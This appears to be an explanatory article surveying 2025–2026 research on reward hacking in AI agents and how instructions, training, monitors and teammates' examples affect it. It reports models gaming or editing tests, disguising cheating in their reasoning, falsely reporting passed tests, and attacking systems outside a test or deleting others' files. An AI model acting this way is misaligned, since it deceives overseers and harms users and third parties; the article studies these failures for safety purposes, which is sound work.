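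Zhong and colleagues tried four prompt wordings on short coding problems with contradictory tests. They always told the model not to modify the tests. In the loosest wording, they also asked it to pass all the tests, while in the next they asked it only to implement the function according to the specification. With either wording, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. In the strictest, they told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%. The wording did not significantly affect performance on the original problems.

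The looser wordings gave no instruction for handling a wrong test. Programmers often treat tests as part of the specification, so a model might reasonably conclude that the user wanted it to pass them. GPT-5's fall to 1% suggests that much of its cheating on these problems came from this gap in the instructions. It is harder to explain o3's remaining 33% as a misunderstanding, because o3 had been explicitly warned about this situation.

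Wording made less difference in the large software projects. The table shows how often models cheated there when the tests contradicted each other.

| Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser wording | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict wording | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Strict wording, with a way to stop and flag the problem | 9% | 12% | Much smaller reduction |

The models in the first two rows had to continue for a fixed number of turns, and they received a report of failed tests after each unsuccessful submission. In the last row, a model could end the run immediately by submitting a phrase asking for human help. This option may have worked because it gave the model an alternative to submitting another failing program. A developer who tells an assistant to report faulty tests should therefore also check that the program running the model lets it stop and report them.

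Limiting access to the tests also reduces cheating. Hiding them cut cheating almost to zero, but the models did worse on the original tasks because they had less information. Letting models read the tests but not change them avoided this drop in performance. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but other models could still write code that recognised the tests.

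### Can an instruction rule out every shortcut?

Models can exploit more than tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a customer-service agent was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, but it could raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry customers. In another, an agent had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. A grading program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read this program and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

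The researchers then told the models not to use the relevant exploit, for example by instructing the customer-service agent not to choose who received the link. This reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already cheated rarely. It almost ended cheating in a sales task, where agents could reach their quota by recording invalid sales, but reduced it much less on programming problems with a faulty test.

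When told to skip any task they couldn't complete, models invented answers for the empty file less than 3% of the time, except Grok, which did so 7% of the time. Across the impossible tasks, telling models what to do if they couldn't complete a task greatly reduced cheating in those from OpenAI and xAI, but made no difference or slightly increased it in others.

The researchers had to know the exploit in advance to write these instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect prompts to work less well in real use, because developers won't know every exploit. For example, a developer could prohibit special cases for the tested dates and still get a function that changes its answer after the first call.

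A more general set of rules may cover more of these possibilities. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B a list of principles against reward hacking before it attempted tasks from ImpossibleBench, and its rate of cheating fell from 27% to 2%. They expect the effect to weaken in longer tasks, partly because agents often summarize earlier text to save space, and the summary may omit some of the rules. Adding a prompt that encourages cheating may also remove most of the benefit. The experiment used only one model and mainly one kind of task, so it doesn't show how well the principles would prevent other exploits.

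### When following the instruction costs reward

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model earns reward by disobeying. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, they trained four open models on difficult programming problems. The program that ran the tests had three known loopholes, one of which let a solution end the testing early and report success. The researchers described all three in the models' instructions, using five framings that ranged from asking the models to exploit them to forbidding it.

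All four models learned to cheat. Prohibitions delayed the cheating and made it less common but did not prevent it. During training, the share of solutions that passed the faulty test program rose, while the share that passed a stricter one stayed near zero.

This happened because an instruction affects which attempts a model makes, but training reinforces whichever attempts score well. Suppose a prohibition cuts the share of attempts that use a loophole from 10% to 1%. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, those few attempts are still the only ones that earn a reward, so training makes them more likely. To stop this, the prohibition would have to prevent nearly every such attempt, or the reward would have to depend on whether the model obeyed it.

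The experiment was a hard test for instructions because the problems were difficult and even the prompts that prohibited the loopholes explained how those loopholes worked. With easier problems, honest solutions would also earn rewards, so the model would be less likely to learn the forbidden method.

When the prompt opposed cheating, the models' written reasoning often hid their cheating or presented it as something else. When the researchers tested one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it still identified the loopholes as reward hacking, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

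Developers can try to make the reward match the instruction by using a monitor to detect cheating and penalise it. METR warns that this also favours cheating that the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring program so that the cheating no longer earns reward.

### Do these habits outlast training?

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair had received further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, mainly on tasks with answers a program can check. It gamed its instructions more often than the first in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding tasks in this kind of training.

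Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. Without access to the training data, the researchers also can't tell whether the models had learned particular exploits or had become more likely to consider cheating because they reasoned more.

Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whether training makes a model favour what it thinks a grader rewards. Besides the promise that o3 could break, they used harmless choices in programming style, such as writing a loop or a more compact expression. As before, two copies of a model learned opposite claims about what the grader and another party, such as users, preferred. The difference in how often the copies wrote the compact expression showed which party's preference influenced the model more.

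During training, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users or developers. Its preference changed much less when neither party was a grader, so it is unlikely that the model had simply become more responsive to stated preferences in general. After gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, was trained to reward hack, it also followed the grader much more strongly. The average difference between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

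Højmark and colleagues used invented documents because a model may recognise a conflict in its prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the user because it expected a grader to reward that choice. A model can therefore follow an instruction in an experiment like ImpossibleBench because it expects a reward for doing so, which is the same reason it would ignore an instruction elsewhere.

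When reward overrides an instruction, the effect can be much more serious than a choice of programming style. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 real training environments that they knew it could exploit. They then put it in simulated cybersecurity tests. In one, they told the model that it had access to the real internet but was not allowed to attack anything outside the test. It still attacked another organisation's systems, even after describing them as real. Before this training, it had never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations.

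The same model appeared to behave well in evaluations without a clear grader or a way to earn reward by misbehaving, so ordinary instruction-following tests could miss the problem. The researchers deliberately used environments with known flaws, which developers normally try to find and remove. The result therefore shows what such training can do, not how a typical released model behaves.

### When honest attempts keep failing

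A model often cheats only after trying to do the task properly. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model's internal activity changes as its attempts fail. They had models write 1,774 short stories, none of which involved cheating, in which everyday tasks went well or badly. They then compared the models' internal activity on the two kinds of story to find a pattern they call *task badness*.

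On impossible coding tasks, this pattern grew from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of Qwen3.6-27B's activity over the ten turns before the model cheated. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After the model tampered with the tests, the pattern weakened almost to the level seen in solvable tasks.

To test whether the pattern contributed to the cheating, the researchers subtracted some of it from the model's activity as it worked. On one task, this reduced cheating from 97% to 39%. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but kept submitting honest repairs for longer. On another task, adding the pattern raised cheating from 41% to 87%. The model understood the problem equally well in both cases, which is good evidence that the difference came from a change in what it pursued.

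Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating on the first task, but the developer would be no better off, because it also stopped the model from recognising failure. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even just after a message that it had failed.

No particular level of the pattern makes cheating inevitable. In 73% of runs without cheating, the pattern reached the level at which other runs cheated. The pattern's relationship to cheating also differs between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished runs that cheated from runs that solved the task, but not from runs that failed without cheating.

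### Copying a teammate

An agent that works with others also sees what they have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated.

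Most agents copied a cheat even when its label said that it had been rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Agents also cheated again on new problems, where they had no teammate's work to copy. The rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

An agent that sees an accepted cheat may learn both how to exploit the test and that the people in charge tolerate cheating. But tolerance can't explain why agents copied a rejected cheat. A developer who finds one assistant's special case for February 1900 should therefore both reject it and remove it from the shared files.

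Models differ greatly in how readily they copy cheating from examples. Hu and colleagues showed several models ten passing solutions from an agent that had learned to cheat, then gave them other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 used the same kind of cheat in 84.9% of its solutions, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

### How much do current models cheat?

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, cheated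 in 8.0% of runs.

Very capable models can have low cheating rates. ImpossibleBench found in 2025 that more capable models generally cheated more, but AISI's later tests found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including its training to behave well, matter a great deal.

Gray Swan's definition includes gaming a test, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent asked to free space in a shared file store deleted a file that another team was still using. The agent may have misread the request, as when an agent deletes the only backup to free space on a server. The rates measure how often agents do something unacceptable to finish a task, but not how often they knowingly put a score ahead of an instruction.

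### People can trust an instruction too much

METR also gave its tasks to human testers and paid them more for higher scores. It knows of only one case of a person cheating the way the models did. The comparison is imperfect because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

People can make the opposite mistake and follow an instruction when the rewards show that it is wrong. In a 2009 experiment, Bradley Doll and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between symbols that paid off with different probabilities. The researchers falsely told participants that one symbol was the most likely to pay off, or the least. This information continued to influence participants' choices even though their own results contradicted it.

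The model that best fitted their choices had a *confirmation bias*. It gave extra weight to results that agreed with the instruction and less weight to those that didn't. Suppose the instruction recommends a symbol that wins one point 40% of the time and loses one point otherwise, for an average of −0.2. A learner that counts each win double and each loss at half its value would estimate the average as 0.8 − 0.3, or +0.5, and keep choosing the symbol.

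The football players that Kuhlmann and colleagues trained could eventually unlearn bad advice because the advice did not change their rewards. In Doll's experiment, the instruction seems to have changed how people learned from rewards, so more experience did not necessarily correct it. An agent that always put instructions first would do well in ImpossibleBench, where the instructions were right and the tests were wrong, but it would make the same mistake as Doll's participants, who followed a wrong instruction even though the rewards were right.
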